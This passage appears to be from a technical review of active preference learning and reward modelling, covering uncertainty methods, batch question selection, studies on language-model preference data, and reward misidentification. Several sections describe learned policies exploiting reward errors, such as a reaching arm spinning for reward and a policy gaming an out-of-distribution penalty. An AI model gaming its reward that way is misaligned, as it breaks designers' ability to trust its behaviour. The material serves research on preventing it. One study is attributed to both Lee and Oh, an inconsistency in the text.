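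Policies trained on the stored data with the learned rewards were of similar quality across all five methods, so better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. These policies were as good as those trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. For these tasks, a designer would have little reason to prefer PreferenceEKF except to save time.

### Calibrated predictions and useful uncertainty

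A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people give those answers. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model predicts 90% for 100 questions and is right on 80, then predicts 60% for another 100 and is right on 60. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

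PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. It came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between prediction and answer. These comparisons used one walking task and three seeds, so they are much less reliable than the main results.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is useful for choosing questions. Gleave and Irving's ensemble gave well-calibrated predictions on average, even though disagreement between its members was a poor guide to error. A model that predicted 50% for every question would also have almost no calibration error if the order of the two options were random.

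A more demanding test evaluates a model's predictions for several answers together. If a driver is equally likely to be eager or patient, the model should predict about 50% for each of two lane-swapping questions before seeing any answers. It should also treat the two answers as correlated, since a driver who prefers to pass ahead once will probably prefer to do so again. A model that treats the answers as independent predicts each one equally well on its own, but it doesn't use the first answer to improve its prediction of the second.

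*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) found that, on artificial prediction problems, most uncertainty methods performed similarly on single predictions after tuning but differed on joint ones. Their performance on joint predictions was closely related to how well they made decisions. Zhou and Biyik measured only single predictions and left joint ones to future work.

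*RewardUQ* also suggests that the uncertainty method may not be the most important choice. It compared two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a last-layer Laplace approximation on language reward models, and no method was consistently best. The model's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods that relied on frozen features did much better when those features came from a model already trained on preferences. They did worse than methods that adjusted the features when the features came from a general-purpose language model.

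### Choosing language-model comparisons with Laplace

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which pairs of language-model responses to compare. The final layer has about 512 parameters, so its Hessian can be calculated exactly. Training also adjusts about 6 million parameters in the last two layers of the network, but the uncertainty estimate covers only those 512.

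The program samples a reward from its belief and picks the response with the highest score. It then gives each possible rival a score

α × strength + (1 − α) × uncertainty

after putting both quantities on the same scale. Strength is the rival's predicted chance of winning, and uncertainty is the variance of the predicted result against the first response. With α = 1 the program considers only strength, and with α = 0 only uncertainty.

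Averaged over three runs, the reward model predicted 59.7% of held-out choices correctly after 1,400 comparisons with the best setting, α = 0.5, and 56.1% with pairs chosen at random. Every other value of α also beat random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the accuracies were 63.5% and 54.9%, but these come from a single run. The accuracy with random pairs was lower than with 1,400 comparisons, which suggests the results vary a good deal between runs.

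It's also unclear how much the uncertainty estimate helped. The best setting with 3,500 comparisons was α = 1, which ignores uncertainty when choosing the second response, although sampling still affects the first. All the preference labels came from another reward model, not people.

Cercola and colleagues make a stronger case that their method scales. On an artificial optimisation problem with ten inputs, a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their method completed all 4,000.

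### Where PreferenceEKF is less convincing

The warm-up answers are not essential. Zhou and Biyik repeated the main test without them, using random directions for A, and PreferenceEKF still beat all four competing methods. On one walking task, random directions did worse than directions from the warm-up when few were used, but did as well or better when more were used. A designer can therefore avoid choosing the directions from eight answers, but may have to update a larger belief.

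On crowd-sourced answers from real people to the same 12 tasks, none of the five methods predicted well, and none did better with active questions than with random ones. The researchers suspect that the annotators had different preferences. A Gaussian belief has only one peak, so if half the answers came from the eager driver and half from the patient one, the peak would end up near z = 0, which describes neither driver.

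This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments used answers from just one person. PreferenceEKF is intended for use with a single person, and the evidence that it works in that setting comes from synthetic labellers. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling did best in a test on real robot-arm recordings, but that test also used automatic labels, which always ranked a successful attempt above a failed one.

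Ten frames from one of the image tasks contain 211,680 numbers, and the computation needed for the filter's update grows with the cube of the input size. Zhou and Biyik therefore use a pretrained image network to turn each frame into 512 numbers, then average these across the frames in a segment. Averaging loses the order of the frames, so the reward can't depend on which of two events came first.

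The image version also needs 150 warm-up answers, more than twice the 60 questions in the main tests. After the warm-up, the program freezes the image network and tracks uncertainty only in the small reward network on top. Like last-layer sampling, it therefore cannot represent uncertainty about the image features. PreferenceEKF performed about as well as an ensemble on the three image tasks.

Zhou and Biyik don't know whether a small subspace will be enough for reward models as large as today's language models. One alternative is to drop the fixed directions and approximate the belief over all the parameters. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) does this with computation per update that grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, but it doesn't apply the method to preferences.

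PreferenceEKF also chooses one question at a time, so several people can't answer in parallel as they can with a batch.

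## Choosing a batch of questions when the features are learned

Bıyık and Sadigh wanted to combine batches with learned features, which is hard because their method uses the features at every step of building a batch.

### Three uses of the same features

The 2018 program uses φ to represent its belief about the weights, since a weight means nothing without the feature it multiplies. It also uses φ to score each question, because the predicted answer depends on w · ψ, and to measure how similar two questions are, by the distance between their ψ vectors. With handcrafted features, Bıyık and Sadigh could compute ψ for all 500,000 candidate pairs once and reuse the results in every round.

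If a network supplies φ, retraining it changes all three. The old belief is about weights on features that have since changed, so the program has to rebuild it from all the answers so far. The scores change too, so the lane-swapping question, for example, becomes useful once the network represents which car is ahead. Two questions that used to look different may now look like copies, or the reverse.

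Recomputing all this needn't take long. If any two clips can form a question, 1,000 clips give 499,500 pairs, but the network only has to process each clip once. A more serious problem is that the program chooses every question in a batch using the features the network has at that point. If a person answers 60 questions in batches of ten, the program can improve the features only five times before choosing the last batch. If it asks one question at a time, it can improve them 59 times before choosing the last question. Starting with small batches, as Biyik and colleagues suggest for fixed features, therefore makes even more sense when the features are learned.

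### The same three questions before and after training

Suppose the program has three candidate questions about the car and room for two.

- Question 1 compares passing ahead of another car at full speed with passing behind it at half speed.
- Question 2 compares passing ahead with a wide gap and passing behind with a narrow one, at equal speeds.
- Question 3 takes place on a clear road, and compares full speed with half speed for eight of the ten steps.

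With the four handcrafted features, the ψ vectors for questions 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 2.5, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2.5) and (0, 2, 0, 0). Questions 1 and 3 therefore seem to be about speed, and question 2 about distance.

Suppose that after a round of answers, a network has learned one feature for who passes first and another for speed when the road ahead is clear. The new ψ vectors might be (2, 0.5), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The table gives the similarity exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²) from the determinantal method, with σ = 1.

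| Pair | Handcrafted features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 2 | 0.002 | 0.88 |
| Questions 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Questions 2 and 3 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

If all three questions have the same score, the determinantal method picks questions 1 and 2 before training, and questions 2 and 3 afterwards. Questions 1 and 2 have become nearly identical because both are now about who should pass first.

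The new batch is better only if the new features are right. If this driver does care about the gap but the network hasn't yet learned to represent it, the program will treat questions 1 and 2 as duplicates and may drop the one that would have revealed the mistake.

### Taking the questions with the most disagreement

Most neural methods for robots already ask questions in batches, but they score each question separately. Hejna and Sadigh, for instance, pause training at regular intervals and ask the questions with the highest value of

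std(P₁(A), …, P_M(A))

where P₁ to P_M are the probabilities that M reward networks give to an answer of A. This score uses no distances, so it doesn't matter that the features keep changing. But it also does nothing to prevent near-copies. It is a form of greedy selection, which came last when Biyik and colleagues compared batch methods on fixed features.

The risk of near-copies depends partly on the number of candidates. Christiano and colleagues drew ten random pairs for every one they kept, which leaves some variety in the batch, but keeping the top ten of 500,000 leaves much less. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) also takes the pairs with the highest individual information gain, but tries to start from a varied pool. Its planner improves plans over several rounds, and those from the last round alone would be too similar to compare.

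Another option is to make the robot's behaviour more varied. *PB²* (2025) found that an ensemble of reward networks produced about as little variety in behaviour as ignoring uncertainty. It therefore trains several policies at once, along with a network that helps keep them distinct. This gives people more varied clips to compare, but the program still has to choose which comparisons to put in the same batch.

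### Distances and gradients in a learned space

The most direct way to adapt the 2018 methods is to retrain the network, freeze it for one round, and measure distances between its ψ vectors. But the scale of those vectors is partly arbitrary, because dividing every feature by ten and multiplying every weight by ten leaves all rewards unchanged. In the example, this rescaling would give the three questions similarities of at least 0.96, so they would all look like copies. Resetting σ each round would correct a uniform change like this, but not a change in one feature relative to another. Distances have a clearer meaning in a similarity embedding, because it is learned from people's judgments of which trajectories are alike.

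The order of A and B causes a second problem, even with handcrafted features. Swapping them turns ψ into −ψ, which can be far from ψ, so the distance formula can treat two versions of the same question as very different.

A method called BADGE replaces ψ with a gradient that shows how an answer would change the network's last layer. *Gone Fishing* (2021) gives the formula as

g = ∇ℓ(x, ŷ)

where ℓ is the training loss, x is the question and ŷ is the answer the network thinks most likely. For a Bradley-Terry reward with a linear last layer, this works out as

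g = (p − ŷ)ψ

where p is the predicted chance of A, and ŷ is 1 if p is above one half and 0 otherwise. If p = 0.95, the gradient is −0.05ψ, which is short because the network already expects that answer. If p = 0.6, it is −0.4ψ, eight times as long. BADGE then picks a set of gradients that are long and far apart.

Swapping A and B changes the sign of both ψ and p − ŷ, so g stays the same and the mirror-image problem disappears. But BADGE can now treat two almost identical questions as very different. If one has p = 0.51 and the other has p = 0.49, their gradients are −0.49ψ and 0.49ψ, which point in opposite directions. This happens when p is near 50%, as it is for many of the most useful questions.

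*Gone Fishing* proposes an alternative called BAIT, which uses Fisher information, so it doesn't rely on one guessed answer. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) shows that BADGE can be seen as a rough approximation to joint information gain, which suggests computing the joint gain more directly.

### Scoring the answers together

BatchBALD does this with a set of sampled networks. It gives a batch of b questions the score

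H(y₁, …, y_b) − Σ E[H(yᵢ | θ)]

where y₁ to y_b are the answers, θ stands for a network's parameters, and the expectation is an average over the sampled networks. This is the joint information gain that Biyik and colleagues wanted to maximise, written in terms of answers instead of weights. As with a single question, the second part subtracts the person's own uncertainty. BatchBALD builds the batch by adding one question at a time.

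Suppose there are four equally likely networks, for drivers who are eager or patient and hurried or calm. Two lane-swapping questions each get an answer of A with probability 0.9 from an eager driver and 0.1 from a patient one. A clear-road question gets A with probability 0.85 from a hurried driver and 0.15 from a calm one. The gains are:

- either lane-swapping question alone: 0.53 bits
- the clear-road question alone: 0.39 bits
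- both lane-swapping questions: 0.74 bits
- one lane-swapping question and the clear-road question: 0.92 bits

Greedy selection would take both lane-swapping questions, while BatchBALD would take one of each kind. BatchBALD doesn't need a measure of distance between questions, because the predictions already show that the two lane-swapping answers will usually match. Rescaling the features or swapping the options doesn't change which questions it picks.

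The number of sampled networks limits how much of a batch this score can assess. With M equally likely networks, the joint gain can't exceed log₂ M bits, however many questions the batch contains. For five networks, the limit is 2.3 bits. Once a few questions have separated those five, every remaining candidate appears to add almost nothing, so the choice of the other questions is close to arbitrary. A hundred networks raise the limit to 6.6 bits. Sampling with PreferenceEKF takes little compute, which may therefore be more useful for batches than it was for single questions.

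Zhou and Biyik choose only one question at a time, but their filter suggests a way to build a batch. In the update given earlier, the new covariance doesn't depend on the person's answer. The lane-swapping question, for example, would have cut the variance from 0.07 to 0.035 whichever way the driver answered. A program could therefore pick a question, shrink the covariance as though someone had answered it, and use the smaller covariance to pick the next. The mean would stay the same until the real answers arrived. A second lane-swapping question would then score lower than the first without any measure of similarity. This method is untested, and the whole batch would rely on the filter's straight-line approximation.

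### Designs based on Fisher information

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before neural networks, when they had to plan a set of experiments before seeing any results. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of answers would determine the weights. For a linear Bradley-Terry reward, it is

F = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢψᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the questions in the batch. A question contributes a lot if its two options differ strongly in their features but are close in value. A D-optimal design chooses the batch that makes the determinant of F as large as possible.

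In the driving example, if all three answers are equally uncertain, the determinant for questions 2 and 3 is 16 times as large as for questions 1 and 2. Making every feature ten times smaller would divide both determinants by 10,000 and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same if only one feature shrinks, as long as its weight grows to match. Swapping the options in a question has no effect either, because ψψᵀ is the same for ψ and −ψ.

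The full matrix is impractical for a deep network because its size grows with the square of the number of parameters, as *Information Condensing Active Learning* (2020) points out. Shen, Sun and Ton's *Reviving The Classics* (2025) therefore applies the formula only to the last layer of a reward model for text. Each ψ is then the difference between the outputs of the layer below. Like any last-layer method, this ignores uncertainty about the features.

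Even a last layer can be too big for a small batch. If it has 64 inputs, F has 64 rows and columns, and ten questions can't give it full rank, so the determinant is zero for every possible batch. Shen and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to add a multiple of the identity matrix to F, which represents a prior belief about the weights. The other is to add the information from earlier answers, which also makes old questions less likely to be repeated. With batches of ten, earlier answers alone wouldn't be enough until the seventh batch. Adding the identity matrix works from the start, but it makes the ranking depend on the scale of the features again.

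Finding the best batch exactly is still too slow, so Shen and colleagues use an approximation. They start with the information from the entire pool, work out how quickly the determinant would fall as each question's weight is reduced, and keep the questions with the largest effect. For question i, the effect is proportional to

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ψᵢᵀ F⁻¹ ψᵢ

where F now covers the whole pool. This shortcut loses part of what made the determinant attractive, because two identical questions get identical scores and the program may keep both. It does penalise questions that are common in the pool. If 100 identical questions are the only ones about who passes first, each has an effect of 1/100, while a question that is the only one about clear-road speed has an effect of 1. The program would therefore avoid the common question and favour unusual ones, whether or not they matter to the driver.

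*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a D-optimal design to choose both the questions and the people who answer them. This could be useful when several people share a batch and some are more reliable than others.

### What researchers have tested

| Way of choosing a batch | Accounts for near-copies | Tests on reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest ensemble disagreement | No | Simulated robots and games, with neural rewards |
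| Distances between ψ vectors | Yes | Simulated robots and people, with handcrafted features |
| Gradient embeddings (BADGE) | Yes, except near 50% | None found |
| Joint information gain (BatchBALD) | Yes | Text |
| Fisher information | Yes, but only partly with the fast approximation | Text |

No published method seems to learn features from trajectories and use them to choose a diverse batch of questions. A search could have missed one, but Biyik and colleagues still listed this as future work in 2024.

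The closest work is by Shen and colleagues, though it uses text instead of trajectories. They build a reward network on a language model's embedding, train further layers on the answers, and use the last layer to choose the next batch. They compared eight selection rules, including BatchBALD, on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical experimental design methods applied to the last layer gave the best and most stable results.

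Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect trajectory pairs in batches, which lets people answer in parallel. They choose the questions by optimal experimental design and prove guarantees about the resulting behaviour. But this kind of design requires a feature vector for each pair and doesn't provide a way to learn one. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses hand-chosen embeddings, such as the average state and action over a trajectory. Learning was faster when the embedding was closer to the true reward, so the paper recommends building in whatever the designer knows about people's preferences.

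For robots with neural rewards, Nabail and colleagues list coverage, which means spreading questions out, among the existing selection rules. These rules don't yet measure that spread with the features the reward network is learning, although none of the formulas above rules this out. The gap may exist partly because neural methods get their clips as a by-product of training, so they had less need to save time with batches.

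### Two studies of language models that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether carefully selected questions work better than random ones once the model is large.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal designs spend answers on the wrong kind of uncertainty. To predict a choice, the program only has to know which option has the higher reward. Suppose it estimates a difference of 3, give or take 2. The estimate is imprecise, but the difference is almost certainly positive. An estimate of 0.2, give or take 0.8, is more precise but leaves the sign in doubt. Their score for a question is

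D(ψ) − |ŵ · ψ|

where D(ψ) is the margin of error and ŵ is the current estimate of the weights. The two questions score −1 and 0.6, so the program asks the second.

They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. In their example, there are d unrelated questions, and all but one have a clear answer. For the exception, the true difference in reward is a small number ε. A standard design that reduces every margin of error equally needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 questions and ε = 0.1, the standard design needs 10,000 answers and their rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

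Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's HH data, which records human choices between chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Over 50 runs with questions chosen in batches of 50, the reward model trained using the rule predicted held-out choices better than models trained using random questions, uncertainty sampling (which picks questions whose predicted answers are closest to 50-50) or a D-optimal design. The D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun say the D-optimal design stalled because it doesn't use the answers collected, although their formula for it does use the current estimate.

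They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and evaluated the picks with two other reward models. Their method did better than the others at every budget, but its lead over the D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over some of the other methods, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

This is good evidence for choosing questions carefully, but weaker for the 2018 proposal. The features came from a frozen language model, and the program learned only a linear reward from them. The study also scores each question separately, so it doesn't test whether a diverse batch is better than 50 individually good questions. A separate test on artificial data shows the danger of repetition. Of 100 questions, 40 were close calls that differed from the rest in a single shared direction. Uncertainty sampling kept asking about those 40 and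 left the program unsure about many of the easy ones.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and training makes the preferred responses more likely. Across four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, active selection did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model to the original. It also made each cycle of asking and training take about 20.2 times as long.

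Active selection most clearly helped runs prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random questions, its average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and the results varied enormously between runs. With active selection, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The gap was much smaller for the Llama and Qwen models in the same test.

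| | Zhao and Jun | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the answers train | A linear reward on frozen features | The language model itself |
| Where the questions come from | A fixed collection | New responses from the current model |
| Pairs that active selection favours | Uncertain and close in estimated reward | Far apart in estimated reward |
| Who answers | People, whose choices were already recorded | Other AI models |
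| Main measure | Predictions of held-out choices | Wins over the original model, and benchmark accuracy |

The third row may explain much of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues' rule first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then takes the response pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. Zhao and Jun's rule would usually avoid those pairs, because the model is already fairly sure which response is better. Shen and colleagues recommend something in between, and compare a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. Because Oh and colleagues tested no other active rule and name diversity-based methods as future work, their study is strong evidence against one popular rule but not against selection in general.

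Another explanation they offer is that a pretrained model has already learned so much that any reasonable sample of its own responses is enough to steer it. A robot's reward network trained from scratch lacks this advantage, so it might gain more from well-chosen questions. But its features and its pool of clips both change during training, as in the DPO study, which may make it harder to identify a good question in advance.

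### Active and random questions for robots

The results for robots are mixed too. Hejna and Sadigh compared selecting questions by disagreement with selecting them at random for their pretrained reward network. Disagreement helped on some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. Christiano and colleagues had found that selecting by disagreement sometimes made performance worse. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, active selection clearly helped the ensemble but barely helped PreferenceEKF.

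Nabail and colleagues report a larger effect with a different rule. Their program ranks pairs from all the robot's stored experience and favours those with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. Without this rule, the average success rate over training fell from 76.1% to 69.3% across ten robot-arm tasks. The largest drop was on sweeping an object into a hole, from 36.4% to 11.2%. The rule also did better than disagreement and entropy on the harder tasks they tested. With entropy, which picks pairs whose predictions are closest to 50%, the robot almost never opened a door.

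These averages come from a small number of runs per task, and a synthetic labeller gave all the answers. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from asking about uncertain clips and how much from asking about good ones. Comparing good clips gives the reward network information about the behaviour the robot is trying to learn, even if the network's predictions are no more uncertain there than elsewhere.

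### Questions people can answer

A synthetic labeller can compare two clips that differ by a fraction of a degree in one joint. When Hejna and Sadigh asked real people, they found that the two clips in the questions with the most disagreement often looked identical. They let users skip a question instead of guessing, mixed in more random questions so that difficult ones came up less often, and let the policy train for longer between rounds of questions. On the robot-arm tasks, people found the questions easier with the pretrained reward than with PEBBLE, probably because the pretrained reward encouraged the robot to interact with objects, which made the clips easier to tell apart.

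Information gain can select questions people can't answer. It subtracts the person's own uncertainty to avoid such questions, but it calculates that uncertainty from the reward model, which doesn't account for the limits of human eyesight. Suppose two clips differ only by a tiny movement. Half the sampled networks give a 90% chance that the person will prefer A, and the other half give 10%. The calculated gain is 0.53 bits, but someone who can't see the difference will guess, so the true gain is zero. The program will then treat the guess as evidence and adjust its features to fit it.

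Diversity within the batch doesn't solve this, because questions can be very different from one another while each compares two clips that look the same. Learned features make this more likely because they can magnify a difference that no one would notice, whereas a large difference in a handcrafted feature such as speed or distance is usually visible.

One remedy would be to include the chance of guessing in the answer model:

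P(A) = (1 − g) p + g/2

Here p is the reward model's prediction and g is the chance that the person can't tell the clips apart. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula with g fixed at 0.1 for every question. If g could vary, the program might set it to 0.8 for the two nearly identical clips. The networks' predictions would become 58% and 42%, and the gain would fall from 0.53 bits to about 0.02, so the program would ask a different question. The program could estimate g from the questions that people skip.

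## Whether a reward that predicts choices is the right reward

Reward misidentification is when a reward predicts choices well but leads to bad behaviour. It can happen when the search for the highest-scoring behaviour finds something unlike anything people were asked to choose between. Testing the reward on choices held out from training doesn't show whether it scores that behaviour correctly.

A model that can use any input is particularly likely to learn a wrong reward that still predicts the person's choices, because many functions of the inputs fit the same answers. Some of these functions rely on an input that the person doesn't care about but that is correlated with one they do care about, and others use the right input in the wrong way.

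### A feeding robot in numbers

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) stud ​ies a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. Let d be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth in units of 10 centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Suppose the true reward at each step is −|d|, but a network learns −d instead. The table compares the two rewards on three short trajectories.

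| Trajectory | d at each step | Total, absolute distance | Total, signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reaches the mouth | 3, 1.5, 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| B: stops short | 3, 2.5, 2 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| C: continues behind the head | 3, 0, −3 | −6 | 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, both rewards predict a 95% chance that the person will prefer A to B. They agree on every other comparison in which the spoon stays in front of the face, so asking more questions of this kind can't distinguish them. But the absolute distance gives C an 18% chance of beating A, while the signed distance gives it 99%. A robot that maximises the signed distance will move the spoon as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

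Tien and colleagues found this error in practice. Their training data included some positions behind the mouth, but not many. If one test comparison in 50 included a trajectory like C and the learned reward got all of those wrong, it could still reach 98% accuracy.

### High accuracy and poor behaviour

Their study was the first to examine the problem systematically in preference learning. The other two main tasks were moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. This gave 324 trajectories, ranging from expert to useless. A synthetic labeller compared all 52,326 pairs. The researchers then fitted a reward network and trained a policy on it for a million steps.

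| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45 | 277 | 17 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3 | 124 | 10 |

The last two rows rule out a failure of policy training. If training had failed to find good behaviour, the more successful policy would have scored higher under the learned reward. It scored lower on all three tasks, so training had found behaviour with a higher learned reward.

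The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the test comparisons, the network had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But faster joints went with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive value. The policy spun the arm much faster than any arm in the data, which turned that small value into a large score.

The number of comparisons overstates how much information the data contained. The labels were consistent, so most of them could be inferred from others, and a complete ranking of 324 trajectories contains at most about 2,240 bits. The failure also didn't occur in every case. For a simulated cheetah whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the network trained on the most data gave the better policy the higher score.

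### Inputs, network size, wrong answers and hidden state

Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that the true reward doesn't use, such as joint angles and speeds. This improved performance on the reaching task almost in proportion to the number of inputs removed. It didn't help on the feeding task, where the network had misused an input that the true reward depends on.

Larger networks didn't reliably help, except on feeding with the most data. One test measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, with 0 meaning equivalent. The larger network's reward was slightly closer than the smaller network's on behaviour like the training data (0.21 compared with 0.23), but further away on the behaviour that policies produced during training (0.71 compared with 0.60).

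Wrong labels made behaviour much worse while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. A designer who chose between rewards by held-out accuracy could therefore choose the worse one. In a test where just under 3% of the labels were wrong, adding more data appeared to make behaviour worse.

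Hiding part of the state hurt performance the most. When the reward network had no information about the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward without that information succeeded 99% of the time, so only the reward network needed it. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, probably because this test used a larger reward network.

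### Rewards that no answer can tell apart

One question about the back of the head could distinguish signed from absolute distance, but other differences would remain after any number of answers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ones, assuming unlimited answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and cover every possible trajectory.

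If people compare pieces of trajectories of any length, including single steps, their answers determine the reward for every step that can happen. Steps that can't happen could have any reward. If people compare only complete trajectories from the starting states, the answers also can't detect an extra reward at each step of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Φ can be almost any function of the state, as long as it has the same value at every starting state. Adding this term is called potential shaping.

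Suppose Φ is 10 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. A car starts in the middle lane, moves left, and returns to the middle one step later. The first step adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The second adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, or −9 after discounting. The total is zero, so the extra term doesn't change the person's answers or the best way to drive.

This ambiguity is harmless only while γ stays the same. If a designer reuses the reward in a planner with γ = 0.5, the detour is worth 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the car gains reward by visiting the left lane for no reason. Changing the environment can also matter, because trajectories from a simulator in which food can't fall off the spoon don't constrain the reward for spilling it at all.

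This problem is more serious for demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of how people demonstrate, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be even roughly right after any change in γ or in how the environment responds to actions. This is because the demonstrator's policy depends only on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. If two outcomes are equally likely, rewards of 500 and −500 have the same average as 0 and 0. If the odds shift to 60:40, the first average becomes 100 and the second stays at 0. Even a tiny shift can matter, because the two rewards could be arbitrarily large.

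Comparisons avoid this particular ambiguity because the person sees which outcome happened. The theorem also describes the worst reward that fits the data, and a learning program may well find a less extreme one. For demonstrations, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching experts in environments that respond differently to the same actions determines the reward up to a constant. Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments. This is another reason to vary the environment between questions, as CRED does.

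Perfectly consistent answers can also reveal less than noisy ones. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 3 and 4 for one person and 0, 1 and 4 for another. Both people rank the outcomes in the same order, so consistent answers about which outcome they prefer can't distinguish them. But an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 2 to each, so the first person should take the middle outcome and the second should gamble. If people sometimes choose the worse option, and do so more often when the options are close, the pattern of their mistakes shows the size of the gaps. Seeing that pattern requires many answers to similar questions, which may be why noise only did harm in the experiments by Tien and colleagues.

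### Covering the missing combinations

In practice, the data is limited and some combinations of features rarely appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested how much this matters using chatbot responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. They then trained reward models on datasets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees.

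| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in the test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test would barely show the problem, since accuracy in the first row falls by less than two points. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so a designer could easily run into the problem without doing anything unusual. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend controlling which features appear together when collecting preferences, instead of relying on whatever data comes in.

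Sampling trajectories from the current policy can reveal which combinations are missing from the data. A robot trained on the signed distance would soon produce trajectories like C, and a person would choose A over C, a choice to which the learned reward had assigned a 1% probability. Tien and colleagues tried this approach for 50 rounds. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old data, and continued training the reward and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the behaviour stayed poor. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

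Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success with preference-based reward repair (PBRR). Like the residual reward models of Cao and colleagues, PBRR learns a correction to a handcrafted reward. But in PBRR, a person always compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. If the current policy exploits an error in the reward, the person sees the result next to more ordinary behavior.

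PBRR also limits what the correction can change. When the handcrafted reward already agrees with an answer, training keeps the correction for both trajectories close to zero. When it disagrees, training favours lowering the score of the rejected trajectory over raising the score of the preferred one. With A and C, this would reduce the reward for going behind the head instead of adding reward to everything that happened in A.

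On four simulated benchmarks (pandemic rules, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small grid world), PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning from scratch and residual reward models, and finished better than its reference policy. An ordinary preference loss applied to the same questions gave worse and less stable results. The evidence comes from synthetic labels and three runs per method. On the insulin task, training a policy on the repaired reward for much longer made the policy worse, so the reward probably still had exploitable errors.

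If the policy stayed close to familiar behaviour, the training data would not need to cover every possible behaviour. Tien and colleagues tried this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when a separate network classified the robot's behaviour as unlike the training data. The policy learned to exploit that network too, and performance got worse.

### When the robot can't collect new behaviour

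Sometimes the program can only request preferences about stored trajectories. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six grid-world tasks to test this case. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In trajectories where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, still water is a reliable sign of success, so a network may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

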